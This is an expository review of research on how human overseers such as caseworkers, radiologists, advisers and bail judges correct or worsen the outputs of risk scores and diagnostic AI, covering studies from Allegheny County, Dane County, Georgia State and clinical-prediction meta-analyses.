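A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see more directly whether workers catch errors. The county's hotline began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool predicted the risks of foster-care placement and of further calls about the child, and displayed the higher of the two as a score from 1 to 20. Some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation could omit parts of a family's history. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong.

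De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with what workers did, excluding calls that workers were legally required to investigate. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the others. Workers who relied only on the displayed score would have investigated both groups at similar rates.

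Visits to the families also supported the workers' choices. After investigating, the agency offered services to more than half of the underestimated families in this band, but to only 15 percent of the others.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The top band was the only one in which they investigated overestimated cases less often than correctly scored ones. In that band, a placement score of 18 or more made investigation the default, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66 percent of all cases with this "mandatory" label and 57 percent of those given it by mistake.

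The workers could correct scores because they had heard the call and could consult the county's records, where the family's history was still accurate. The scores lacked these facts only because of a bug. Any worker could find them by opening the file, so correcting the scores required knowledge of the case but not acquaintance with the family. Overseers can therefore correct individual errors without knowing that the system is faulty.

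Correcting one case did not repair the tool, which scored the next family using the same broken queries. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool displayed a score without its inputs. If it had displayed them, workers might have seen a zero where they knew there were earlier reports and noticed the fault. They might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the records.

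The workers' decisions changed when the tool arrived. Among cases whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share that workers investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. They therefore can't just have been ignoring the score and deciding as they always had. But these workers had learned the job before there was a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who have always had one would consult the records as carefully.

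The study is also narrower than its title suggests. Its main benchmark is the tool's own recalculated score, so the results show how well workers made up for a fault in the calculation. They are weaker evidence about the ordinary errors of a model running as designed, where there is no correct score to recover.

Not all departures from a risk score reflect facts about the family. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior workers at a child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior ones to send a case with the same score for investigation, so a family's chance of being investigated depended partly on who took the call. Senior workers may notice more, or they may be more cautious.

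### Racial gaps in the same county

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues used Allegheny's data to ask whether workers' decisions were more even-handed than the tool's would have been. They compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that followed the score alone. The county then told them that their data misidentified some children and sent them better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues reran all the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

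| | First analysis | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated under the score alone: Black and white children | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Investigated by workers with the score: Black and white children | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Accuracy of the score alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of workers with the score | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main finding held on the corrected data. The score alone would have produced a gap of 17.9 percentage points between Black and white children, compared with 7.1 points for the workers. The accuracy result reversed, with the score more accurate in the first analysis and the workers more accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think these data settle which is more accurate. They add that "accurate" here means matching the outcomes the tool was designed to predict, and that judging workers on those outcomes is like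 scoring a player on "a game they are not actually playing", because the workers had other aims.

Given the corrected figures, "reduce" also seems to mean that the workers did not adopt the tool's disparity, rather than that they narrowed their own. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 50.5 percent of Black children and 42.7 percent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points, and the gap was almost the same afterwards. Under the hypothetical rule, 58 percent of all children would have been investigated, more than the workers investigated in either group, so some of the difference in disparity between the rule and the workers may come from the number of families investigated.

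The right gap depends on how much danger the children were in, which nobody can observe directly, so a gap of 7 points is not necessarily closer to it than a gap of 18. Case knowledge may also not explain the smaller gap. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), a study of college advising, describes the Allegheny workers as mindful that the data behind such tools may reflect systemic biases. If so, they were drawing on what they knew about the system as well as the families.

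In the Colorado trial, using the score corrected the workers' decisions instead. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children, a difference that largely disappeared when teams had the score. Only 170 Black children took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Unlike the studies above, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varied how much people knew about a case. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained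 on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

A patient's history can change what an image means. An opaque area on a lung X-ray might be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The history was off-record information that also helped radiologists interpret what was on the record. The radiologists worked remotely and never met the patients, so personal acquaintance played no part.

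The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not, on average, even though they were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. The panel also had the clinical history, which could make the history look somewhat more useful than it is, though Agarwal and colleagues report similar results with other standards of accuracy.

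The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but not always when they should have. Diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions had high confidence and got worse when they were uncertain. The AI also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

That is odd, because an extra piece of information should never hurt someone who reasons correctly, since she can always disregard it. Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how a radiologist updates her view. In simplified form it is

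log(new odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(her own odds).

Her own odds are the odds she gave the disease after looking at the X-ray and any history. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent, given what she already knows. In ideal reasoning, b and d both equal 1.

The first error is automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologist gives the AI too little weight compared with her own judgement (b is smaller than d). The second is signal dependence neglect. She treats the AI's prediction as independent of what she has already seen, when both may be based on the same feature of the X-ray.

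Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. The AI also gives 70 percent, entirely because of the same shadow, so she should stay at 70 percent. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she multiplies the two odds and gets 49 to 9, or 84 percent. The caseworker who adjusts a score to account for an aunt the model has already counted makes the same mistake.

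Suppose she also gives the AI only half the weight it deserves, so that b is 0.5 and d is 1. She ends up at 78 percent, which is closer to the right answer, because the two errors partly cancel. Telling her to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but make her estimate worse. Automation neglect alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it, as Agarwal and colleagues show, but double counting can make the AI harmful.

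Agarwal and colleagues told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, gave them figures on its performance, and showed them fifty examples of its output. The radiologists had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start. Knowing that the AI used only the X-ray did not stop them from counting the same evidence twice, perhaps because they still didn't know which feature of a particular image had moved the prediction.

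The radiology and Colorado results may differ because of how much the human's information overlapped with the AI's. In Colorado, the child-protection model summarised a family's past, and the most important new information was in the call, which the model didn't use. In the radiology experiment, the person and the AI started from the same image. Grimon and Mills draw the design lesson that giving an algorithm more data is not always better if a human makes the final decision. But the two settings differ in many other ways. For example, the caseworkers decided in teams and the radiologists alone.

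Given the errors that radiologists make, Agarwal and colleagues recommend sending most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees its predictions. If radiologists combined the evidence properly, many more cases would be worth giving to both. The experiment is good evidence that case knowledge has value, and strong evidence against the claim that it is sufficient for overseeing an AI.

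### Advisers who met their students again and again

The closest thing to a study of knowing the affected person is a randomised trial at Georgia State University. It began with students who entered in 2016, and gave 520 students specially trained advisers and 517 the usual ones. The specially trained advisers used software that flagged students at risk, reviewed degree plans regularly and stepped in when something seemed wrong. Five of these advisers held 5,269 meetings with their students over four years, or about ten per student. After four years, their students' grade-point average was 0.16 points higher than the other group's, and after six years their graduation rate was 7 percent higher.

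Schechtman and colleagues read the notes that these advisers kept. One student had a health condition that made walking difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together. Another had enrolled under pressure from a father who had never been able to attend college. That student had promised to give the first year a proper try, so the adviser looked for courses that might be inspiring. Two students wanted to put off mathematics. The adviser agreed for the student who felt lost in the course and planned to take it in the summer, but persuaded the other, who only wanted a break, to take it on time.

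A form might have recorded the health condition, but it seems less likely that one could have captured how seriously to take each student's reluctance about mathematics. To judge that, the adviser had to understand what the facts meant, and probably needed some trust from the student.

Schechtman and colleagues estimated how much of the advising depended on such knowledge. They paired students who had nearly identical records at enrollment, then used a statistical test for human expertise to check whether the advisers' actions still predicted how the students would do. Five of the 20 kinds of action passed the test. Those five accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the cleaned data, so an estimated two in three actions were plausibly targeted using information the software lacked.

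The estimate is probably too high. An action can pass the test without being well targeted, and Schechtman and colleagues prove that this kind of data alone cannot establish good targeting. For example, students who intend to come back next term are more likely to ask for help with next term's schedule, so schedule advice would predict that students stay even if the advice were useless. The estimate also counts every schedule recommendation, although advisers gave one to most students by default. Three of the five actions were associated with worse results. The figures alone fit two explanations equally well, that the advice was bad or that advisers gave it to students in trouble, but the notes support the second.

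The comparison also used only what the university knew about students when they arrived, so grades from later terms counted as information that the algorithm lacked, although an early warning system could easily use them. The same is true of much of what advisers wrote in their notes. Schechtman and colleagues identified 166 reasons in the notes for telling students to make an appointment. Of these, 109 were signs of low engagement, most often that the student had missed an appointment or hadn't made one, which a shared calendar could have shown.

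The study also cannot show when an adviser disagreed with the software or which was right, because the university had not kept the risk scores. Students' relationships with their advisers were less stable than ten meetings per student suggests. Only three of the advisers were working at any one time. One left in autumn 2017 and the replacement left the following summer, so some students had to start again with a new adviser at least twice.

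Eleven institutions took part in the wider trial, and only Georgia State showed significant gains. Others struggled to carry out the programme, for example because they could not keep advisers or did not give students a primary adviser from a central office. At Georgia State, each special adviser had about 150 students, compared with the university's usual 300. The better results may be due as much to time and staffing as to anything advisers learned about individual students, although having time for students is also how advisers get to know them. The trial gives good examples of what advisers can learn by knowing a student, but little evidence of how often that knowledge changes the outcome.

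### What workers do when they set a score aside

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Advisers' notes and caseworkers' records, by comparison, leave out most of what people said. The researchers found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

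This suggests another explanation for the Allegheny result. Displayed scores of 11 to 15 are roughly the middle of the scale. If hotline workers there treated such scores as uninformative, they may have judged each case from the call and the records, and so investigated 60 percent of the underestimated cases without ever thinking that the score was wrong. This would have protected the children just as well, but it would hardly count as overseeing the AI.

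Another finding by De-Arteaga and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Workers investigated the most serious cases, those whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. A score that low should have reassured anyone who took extreme scores seriously, so the workers' own information must have outweighed it in those cases.

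The reasons people give for departing from a score help separate corrections from other departures. In the Colorado training example, a family has a long history and a high score, but the call alleges no abuse. The team would decline to investigate because it was applying a legal standard that the model was never meant to predict, not because it thought the score was wrong about the family's risk. An agency would be mistaken to count this decision as an error by either the algorithm or the team.

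Other reasons concern the facts. A Colorado team that saw scores of 8, 2 and 1 for three children offered voluntary services instead of an investigation, writing that there were "no marks/ bruises" and that the family had used a crisis centre. A supervisor could check both statements without relying on the team's general impression of the parents. The team may still have made up its mind first and found such reasons afterwards to justify its decision. Grimon and Mills could test the decisions themselves only because they had hospital records from outside the agency, and few agencies that ask people to oversee an AI have anything comparable.

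## Studies in which knowledge of the person made decisions worse

Bail courts have a record of outcomes that most agencies lack. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the court later learns whether the people she released came back for their hearings and stayed out of trouble. Using such records from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that most judges made worse decisions when they overrode a risk algorithm than they would have made by following it.

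### Bail judges against the algorithm

The data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gives a defendant points for age, criminal record, current charges and probation status, among other things, and recommends release or detention. Judges saw the recommendation alongside a report on the defendant and were free to ignore the recommendation. They detained 12 percent of the people the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant a missed court date or a new arrest.

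A judge might override the algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or because she agrees with its risk estimates but wants to release more people. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

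Comparing a judge with an algorithm is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them fail, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would also have released 80. The judge released 70 of those, of whom eight failed, and jailed the other ten. If three of those ten would have failed, the algorithm's total would be 11, which is better than the judge's 12, but if six would have failed, its total would be 14, which is worse.

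An answer was possible because the court assigns cases to whichever judge is on shift. This is close to random, so the judges see similar defendants. If a judge releases nearly everyone below a certain score, the behavior of those released therefore shows how nearly all such people behave. Where no judge was quite that lenient, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and read off the misconduct rate at 100 percent release.

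Without that line, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every jailed defendant. A more cautious version extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge in the data and makes those assumptions only about the remaining defendants. Even then, the share is at least 87 percent.

In the main estimate, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

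That last figure is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because it partly reflects which defendants could pay bail. Judges set money bail in nearly half of cases, and a judge who sets the same sum for a dangerous defendant and a harmless one does not choose which of them pays and goes free. When Angelova and colleagues counted only people released without money bail, the share of judges who did worse than random fell to 8 percent, though nearly all judges still did worse than the algorithm.

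The algorithm was a simple points system, and such systems predict only moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to one who doesn't, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges with a more sophisticated model that used the same inputs, and 95 percent of the judges did worse than the model.

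### What the better judges noticed

To find out what the better judges were doing, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into two groups by skill. The high-skill group is somewhat larger than the top 10 percent because it includes every judge who was not clearly worse than the algorithm in the data. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise), so the difference between the groups was not just luck. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, while years of experience made no detectable difference.

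Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores. They also used the algorithm's inputs in the same way. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole than someone else with the same score. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from information that was not in the record.

Angelova and colleagues tested this by modeling the habits of high-skill and low-skill judges separately. Each model used only the recorded facts to predict whom those judges would usually release. The high-skill judges made better decisions than their model, so when they departed from habit they usually had a good reason. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made better decisions by following their own habits consistently and ignoring everything else they learned about the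 defendant.

Some of the information that misled the judges was in the reports. Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill ones to release a defendant who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They may have guessed that out-of-state defendants would go home and not come back, and a wrong guess about a group makes accurate knowledge of the individual harmful. The same judges were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or with an aggravating factor such as a threat to others, although both predicted misconduct.

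In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while low-skill judges gave more weight to race. The high-skill judges also set money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision or conditions concerning drugs and alcohol. Some of their advantage may therefore come from what happened to defendants after release rather than from better decisions about whom to release.

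The named details explain only a little of the low-skill judges' poor results. Their misconduct rate was 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's. The way they habitually used the algorithm's own inputs accounted for 0.7 points of that gap, and adding the facts in the reports raised this only to 1.0. The other 2.5 points came from decisions that fitted no pattern in the records, so an agency could not fix the problem by telling judges to disregard addresses.

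These judges worked from a report and a hearing, and most defendants were presumably strangers to them. The study is strong evidence that off-record information can make decisions worse, but it provides little evidence about an adviser who has met a student ten times. "Private information", the economists' term for whatever the judge has and the algorithm lacks, can also include things unrelated to the defendant, such as whether the local football team won that week.

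### A trial with a different answer

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these findings. It randomised whether the judge at a first hearing saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found, in interim data on 1,891 first arrests, that seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change the error rate. A first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), had found hints that seeing the recommendation made decisions less harsh for women and stricter for high-risk men.

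Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the county had followed the tool alone, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. They concluded that the judge was better than the tool if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from where the county had set the tool's cut-off. When the judge did not see the recommendation, she set cash bail in about 25 percent of cases, while the tool would have recommended it in about 36 percent. Only about a quarter of those arrested were later arrested again. A rule that imposes bail on more people will usually impose more needless bail, even if it ranks them well by risk. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing judge and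 algorithm at the same release rate, whereas the Wisconsin analysis used the recommendations as they stood.

Each comparison suits a different decision. A county considering replacing the judge with the tool needs to know how the tool performs at its present cut-off, and in Dane County it would have been harsher than the judge. But a county could also correct a harsh cut-off by moving it, which requires no knowledge of any defendant. The trial is therefore weaker evidence for the value of knowing the case than for the value of having someone notice that the recommendations are too severe.

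### Clinicians, interviews and formulas

Psychologists had been finding similar results for decades before bail algorithms existed. Paul Meehl, who invented the example of the professor's broken leg, published his review of clinical and statistical prediction in 1954, and many studies followed. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 of them, covering forecasts of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than the clinicians on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly less accurate in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

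*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) found that formulas had a small advantage over clinical judgement, of 0.12 standard deviations. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found a larger advantage in hiring. Predictions correlated at 0.44 with later job performance when a formula combined the information about applicants, and at 0.28 when experts combined it by judgement. Some of those experts knew the job and the organisation well.

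In Grove and colleagues' analysis, clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the information included a clinical interview, even though clinicians learn things in interviews that the forms leave out. This comparison is between studies that also differed in other ways.

In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), students predicted the grades of two fellow students from background information such as earlier grades, and interviewed one of the two first. Their predictions were worse for the student they had interviewed. Some interviewees secretly used a random system to answer the questions, and the interviewers were just as confident in their impressions of them. It seems that people can make a story about a person out of any set of answers. The story then distracts them from facts that predict better, an effect the researchers call dilution.

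This literature is weaker evidence about oversight than it first appears, because most of the studies compared a person's predictions with a formula's, rather than letting the person see and correct the formula's prediction. The few studies in which clinicians outperformed the formula also give some support to the view that knowing the case helps. Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed these studies and thought the clinicians did better partly because they had more information than the formula used.

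*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined bail decisions in New York City. It estimated that using an algorithm's risk predictions to decide whom to release could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. A model trained to imitate the judges also did better than the judges themselves, as in the later study. But the New York judges had never seen the algorithm's predictions and might have improved on them if they had, as the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had the chance to do.

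### Choosing who gets which kind of help

In *What Is the Value Added by Caseworkers?*, Lechner and Smith (2007) found that Swiss caseworkers did about as well as random assignment would have when they assigned unemployed people to training and other programmes in 1998. They used detailed administrative records to estimate how much each programme would have improved a given person's chance of a job. Judges predict who will cause trouble, but these caseworkers had to work out which kind of help would suit each person, a task for which knowing the person might seem to matter more.

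Lechner and Smith offer three possible explanations. The caseworkers may not have known what worked for whom. They may have had another goal, such as giving the most expensive services to the people who were worst off. Or federal minimum participation requirements may have forced them to fill places. Only the first would be a failure of knowledge, and it would show that a caseworker can know her client well and still know little about the programmes.

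Homelessness workers in St. Louis appear to have done better. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied placements made between 2007 and 2014, when the city had no formula for them. They fitted a decision tree with at most four levels to the placements and treated any decision it failed to predict as discretionary. Workers sometimes gave a household transitional housing, a fairly intensive service, when the tree predicted an emergency shelter. Those households stood to gain more from the change than randomly chosen households would have. Households that workers placed in a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing did not stand to lose significantly more than average.

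This is encouraging about caseworkers' skill, but it is poor evidence that information outside the records helped them. Pokharel and colleagues estimated each household's gain with a machine-learning model of the agencies' records. If the records were enough to predict which households would benefit, an agency could have used the model to find them. A larger model also predicted the workers' placements very accurately from the recorded facts (AUC of about 0.95), so anything else the workers knew could have had only a limited influence on those placements.

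### How knowing more can do harm

Vivid events can distort an overseer's judgement even when they have no bearing on the case at hand. In the bail study, judges occasionally heard the case of someone arrested for a very serious violent crime, such as murder or rape, while on release before trial. Usually a different judge had released the defendant. Over their next four shifts, judges who had heard such a case released other defendants 5.4 percentage points less often, and then returned to their usual rate.

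The other defendants had no connection with the crime, and the judges' extra caution did not detectably reduce misconduct. Angelova and colleagues found that the reaction came from the low-skill judges and mainly affected defendants the algorithm rated as low-risk. Release rates dropped by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones. The judges were reacting to facts about someone else. Vivid facts about the defendant himself, such as a tearful mother in court, might distort decisions in the same way, but this part of the study did not test that.

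Officials also use what they know to decide who deserves help. In *Deciding to Discipline*, Schram, Soss and colleagues (2009) asked welfare case managers in Florida whether they would sanction invented clients, by cutting their benefits, for breaking a programme rule. The researchers varied the client's name to suggest her ethnicity, and added or left out discrediting details, such as an earlier sanction. These details made the managers more likely to sanction Black and Latina clients, but not white ones. State records of actual sanctions showed the same pattern for Black clients, and mixed results for Latinas.

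The discrediting detail was true and, in a sense, relevant. A manager could cite it in good faith as a reason for the sanction, and a reviewer who read the file would find nothing wrong. The bias appears only when one compares how managers treat the same fact in different people's files. An overseer who knows only one client, however well, cannot see it, but an analyst might detect it from a thousand files without knowing any of the clients.

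A third danger arises when the overseer shares the system's prejudice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants chose between candidates for jobs or loans with advice from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. They followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own biases.

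The participants could see the candidates' profiles, so they could second-guess the fair system as easily as the unfair one. A biased recommendation does not look odd to someone who would have made the same choice. Meeting the candidates might make this worse, because a face, an accent or a name supplies facts that designers often keep out of a model. Not every group of workers behaves this way. Allegheny County's hotline workers, for example, did not adopt their tool's racial disparity.

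### Aims other than prediction

Defenders of discretion can object that all these studies evaluate officials against a goal they were not pursuing. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may know that he is risky and still think he should have another chance. Counting his next arrest as her error would then be unfair.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing people convicted of felonies. The scores changed who got long sentences, but there was no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. A defendant's age, employment and race all helped to predict when judges would depart from the advice. Judges' aims differed from the tool's most clearly on age. The tool scored young people as high-risk because they reoffend more, but judges were systematically lenient with them, following a long tradition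 of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier research may have mistaken such differences in aims for errors in prediction.

However, not every aim other than prediction is legitimate. If judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently, few people would defend that as a choice of values. Someone who cites other aims has to say which aim explains each departure.

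The objection is much weaker for the bail study, because the law gave those judges a single aim. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges might be pursuing others. Some judges may have cared more about violent crime than about missed hearings, so the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, and 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, which is evidence against the possibility that some were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. When defendants were grouped by race, age, education level or kind of charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. These checks would not detect a judge who spared single parents from jail, but judges would have to do that very often to explain the result.

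Some of the aims that affect bail decisions weaken the case for discretion. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 40 percent in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that the recommendation let judges share the blame if a released defendant did something terrible. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that, just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct. How often a judge overrides the algorithm therefore depends on the risk to her own position as well as on anything she knows about the defendant.

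### The judges who did better, and whether the others could learn

The high-skill judges are the bail study's best evidence that knowing the case helps. Misconduct among the defendants they released was 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm at the same release rate, and their advantage seems to have come from facts that the algorithm lacked. This shows that a person can improve on a score. It also fits the Colorado child protection trial, in which teams who knew the case made good use of a risk score.

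This does not justify letting every judge override the algorithm. A court would need to know which judges do it well, and experience does not predict this. The best available evidence is a judge's own results, but measuring them takes hundreds of cases assigned almost at random. Angelova and colleagues point out that one could also find out what the best judges look at and add it to the algorithm.

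The most hopeful reply is that officials override badly because they never learn how their overrides turned out. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the 74 studies in that analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice, which gives people little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

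Studies with feedback had better joint results by about a third of a standard deviation, though the uncertainty interval ranges from just below zero to 0.69. The association was stronger where the AI also explained its output. Berger and colleagues call this correlational because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not.

Feedback is also harder to give in a courtroom than in a laboratory, because judges may hear that someone they released was arrested again, but they never find out that someone they jailed was harmless. Without other feedback, judges therefore learn to be cautious, and they learn it from the kind of vivid failure that the low-skill judges already overreacted to.

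Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges the characteristics of the people they released who went on to commit misconduct. On its own, a list of failures could mislead. If a third of them had out-of-state addresses, a judge might conclude that the address matters, even if a third of the people who caused no trouble had one too. She would need both figures, and for jailed defendants she would need estimates like those that three economists produced using the random assignment of cases to 62 judges. An agency could do this work and pass on the results. The judge would then learn about defendants in general and about where the score goes wrong, which she could not learn by spending time with one defendant.

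## What knowing the system means, and whether teaching it improves oversight

People mean more by understanding an AI system than knowing where its scores go wrong. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide whether blurred photographs taken from a car contained a traffic light. An AI gave an answer for each photograph. Every participant first read a card about the AI, and the screen showed more information about it during the task. Together, the card and the screen provided five kinds of knowledge about the system.

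| Kind of knowledge | What participants learned about the traffic-light AI | What it can tell an overseer about one output |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and inputs | It looks for traffic lights and other objects, sees only the blurred image, and learned from roads in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area | Which facts the AI can't have used |
| Average accuracy | It is right on 78 percent of images, and people on 72 percent | Nothing that differs from one output to the next |
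| Conditions of failure | It is right on 62 percent of images with one to four traffic lights, and 90 percent of those with more than five | Whether the output belongs to a risky group |
| How it computes an output | A box on the image marks the supposed traffic light | Whether the AI reacted to the wrong thing |
| Confidence in this output | A score accompanies each answer | How likely the answer is to be right, if the scores are reliable |

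A person can have one kind of knowledge without the others. An engineer might be able to explain every layer of a car's neural network without knowing that it misses traffic lights at dusk. Someone who has driven the car for a year might know about the problem at dusk without knowing what a neural network is. The Colorado caseworkers knew what went into their risk score, but they could not tell from this when the score was a poor summary of the past.

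Knowing when an AI tends to fail helps only if the overseer can tell that those conditions apply. The AI did worst on images with one to four traffic lights, but anyone who could count the lights would not need the AI. Participants could see whether it was daytime and whether there were many pedestrians, but the AI's accuracy was close to its average on daytime or overcast images (75 percent) and on images with few pedestrians (76 percent).

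### Why average accuracy is not enough

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people that an AI for identifying birds was 90 percent accurate, but it was right only one time in five for two species of woodpecker. If such an AI labeled 1,000 photographs, 100 of which showed these woodpeckers, and made 100 mistakes, 80 of them would be on the woodpecker photographs.

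An overseer who knows only the average error rate has the same reason to doubt every label. If she checks 100 photographs at random, she can expect to find ten mistakes. An overseer who has heard about the woodpeckers can check the 100 woodpecker photographs and find 80 mistakes, if she can tell the two species apart.

The average does help with one decision, whether to override the AI at all. Someone who would identify 70 percent of the birds correctly on her own should accept every label unless she has a particular reason to doubt one. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, cite a theorem along these lines. A rule that combines a person's judgement with an AI's based only on how accurate each is overall generally can't do better than both of them. Roughly, such a rule can at best match the more accurate of the two, by always siding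 with it.

### The argument for teaching failure modes

The woodpecker example illustrates the whole argument for system knowledge. The AI's errors form a pattern that someone can find by testing the AI on photographs with known answers, and can explain to an overseer in a sentence. Once the overseer knows the pattern, she will look harder at woodpeckers and correct the wrong labels.

Teaching overseers about the system appeals to agencies because one sentence about a failure mode applies to every case of that kind, while a caseworker's knowledge of one family doesn't help with the next. But each premise could be false for a particular system. The argument also assumes that the overseer can recognise when an output fits the pattern, and that she handles such cases better than the AI does. Someone who knows nothing about birds, for example, couldn't correct an AI's mistakes about woodpeckers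 even if she had been warned about them.

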